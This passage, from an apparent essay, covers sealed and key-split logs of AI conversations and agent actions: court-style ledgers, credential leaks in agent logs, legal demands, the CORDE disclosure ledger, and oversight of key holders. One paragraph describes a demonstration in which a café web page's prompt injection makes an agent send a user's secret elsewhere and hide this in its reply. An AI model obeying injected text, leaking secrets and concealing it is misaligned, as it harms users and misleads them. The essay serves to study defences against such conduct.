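| Create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check a proof against one order | A few milliseconds |
| Check a proof against 1,000 possible orders | About a third of a second |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |

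The system is fast enough for all of the roughly 900 federal judges. The researchers simulated it on one computer with random figures, and their 20-second result excludes the time judges would take to send their numbers. The results are good evidence that the computation is practical, but they don't show whether courts would use the system.

The ledger can't force anyone to record what really happened. A company would notice a request that didn't match the ledger and could report it, but if the company colluded with investigators, they could post nothing. To catch this, Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to look for the ledger entries when the data is used as evidence at trial, so data that is never used at trial goes unchecked. The proofs also don't show that the judge was right to approve the surveillance.

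The same method could govern the drug company's records. A court that approved opening a record would post a commitment to its decision, with an expiry date, and the key holders would prove that they had opened only that record. The company would find out once a warning could no longer help a suspect. In the meantime, the public could see that a record had been opened.

### Theft, legal demands and wider access

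Sealed logs are a target for theft, and logs of AI agents are a more attractive one because agents handle passwords and access keys. *Soei* (2026) examined raw logs from 45 sessions of AI software engineering and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. The agents had repeated secrets in their messages and passed them into commands.

*Soei* filters such strings out before storing anything, and found none in the resulting ledger. But investigators may need them, as OpenAI did when it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A filter could replace each long random credential with a hash, so two companies could still tell they had recorded the same one.

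A government can also demand stored data. Prem, which sells private AI services, tells customers that a legal order can make it hand over whatever data it has at the time, and that after a response it has only metadata, not content. A provider that keeps a sealed log for a year could be ordered to hand over a year of conversations. Dividing the key between countries would make such an order harder to enforce, but would also slow legitimate investigations.

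Security researchers have long opposed building this kind of access into private communications. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) responded to renewed calls for guaranteed law enforcement access to encrypted data. They argued that well-designed systems throw keys away after use so that a thief can't read old messages, whereas guaranteed access means keeping the keys. The extra machinery adds flaws, and whoever stores the keys becomes a target. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), many of the same researchers opposed software that scans files on people's own devices, partly because a system built to find one kind of illegal material could easily be made to look for others.

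Access to the drug company's log could widen in the same way. The holders might agree at first to open records only for suspected weapons work. Later laws could add fraud, then leaks to journalists. These changes would require no new technology, because three shares open a record whatever the reason.

Daniel Weitzner co-wrote both *Keys Under Doormats* and the paper on sealed court orders. The two positions are compatible because the companies in the court system already hold data they can read, and the ledger makes that access easier to check without adding more. The strength of the objection to a sealed log therefore depends on what the log replaces. If a provider now keeps readable conversations for 30 days, encrypting them and dividing the key reduces the number of people who can read them. If it keeps nothing, the log creates new access and needs a much stronger case.

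### Conditions for an opening

Supporters of sealed logs can reply that access needn't widen if the parties set narrow conditions in advance. Those conditions could depend on the purpose of opening the records.

| Purpose | Who must agree | What they open | When the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The customer and two others | The messages behind the fail | Immediately |
| Incident | The court and two others | Records from named dates | When the court's seal expires |
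| Audit | The auditor and two others | A random sample | Before the audit starts |

Anthropic already applies several such conditions to the conversations it keeps for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after the 30 days, unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

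These rules protect customers' conversations from casual reading but help investigators less. A conversation that the monitor wrongly passed has no flag, so it is normally deleted after 30 days. Investigators can't rely on flags to find what the monitor missed, so an incident has to count as a separate reason to open a record.

Under Anthropic's newer safeguards for businesses and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer can hold the whole key. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, even Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. An investigator who suspects the customer can therefore request the records only from that customer.

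A promise to log every opening of a sealed record is weak if the people who make it can open a record without logging it. CORDE is designed to prevent this. Before any of a user's data leaves the enclave, the software must write the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a ledger the user can inspect. If the ledger doesn't confirm the entry, the data stays inside. The user's software also checks that the enclave writes to the same ledger the user reads, since a provider could otherwise record its disclosures in one ledger and show users another.

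Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an AI agent that a user had told to keep a secret. The user then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a prompt injection telling the agent to send the secret to another address and not mention doing so, and the agent obeyed. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the ledger contained the outgoing request, including the secret. The user reported the leak to the provider without revealing the secret. A second AI agent, inside the enclave, read the saved conversation and wrote a short report that identified the web page as the cause and left the secret out. The ledger also recorded that report before the provider received it.

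In a test with 723 tasks, the declarations slowed the average task by 0.44%, and all 13,402 requests that the outside tools received matched an entry in the ledger. Logging each disclosure therefore adds little delay. The investigation is less convincing, because the provider had to accept an AI model's account of the evidence, and METR's agents made serious mistakes in the same kind of work. A person would still need to read the record of a disputed incident.

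CORDE also assumes that the provider will avoid misconduct that users could notice, so it deters a provider only if users check the ledger. A company can assign someone to read it, but most individual users probably won't read it themselves.

CORDE lets users see each disclosure immediately, which suits an appeal but could warn a suspect. Sealing the entry until a set date, as in the court system, would delay the notice. It would still go to the account holder, so if the customer is a law firm, its clients might never learn that somebody had read about their cases.

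Access to the sealed records could be set to expire. If opening them takes three of five key shares, three holders can end all access by deleting theirs, even if copies of the encrypted records survive elsewhere. But holders can't prove that they kept no copy of their shares. An early expiry date would also destroy evidence of incidents that come to light late, as Anthropic's January break-in did.

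Records held by somebody else can partly make up for an early deletion. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which any outside service that an AI agent contacts signs a receipt for what the agent did. If the drug company's agent ordered a chemical, the supplier would sign the receipt, encrypt it so that only the company could read it, and add it to a public log. The company could refuse to decrypt the receipt but could not remove it from the log, so a court would know what to ask for.

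### Overseeing the key holders

People who can open the records gain power over everyone whose conversations are in them. They could accept a weak reason, give in to pressure, or reveal what they read. *Acsesor* describes services that store other people's passwords and keys as a ripe target, and a single custodian of the records would be one too. Several custodians are safer than one, but not if they approve every request.

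Published totals would help outsiders notice this. The holders could use the courts' method to report how many requests they received, how many they refused and how many openings confirmed a suspicion. If they approved all 200 requests in a year, the requests might have been well founded, or the holders might have stopped reading them. Outsiders can't tell which from the totals alone, so somebody outside the group has to read a sample of the decisions and the records the holders opened.

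The holders may not know how others used the access they approved. According to Frankle and colleagues, America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises national security surveillance in secret, has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies comply with its orders. A group that approves the opening of AI records would have the same difficulty unless the enclave reported back exactly what it had released and to whom.

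In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Similar rules would suit an auditor who helped decide when to open a sealed record, but the provider should not write them, since some of the records would concern its own mistakes.

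Once a seal expired, the drug company could also check the holders' work by comparing the stated reason for an opening with its own copy of the conversations. It would have good reason to complain if the two didn't match. It would need to take that complaint to someone who didn't approve the opening, so the court that holds a share should not also hear the case.
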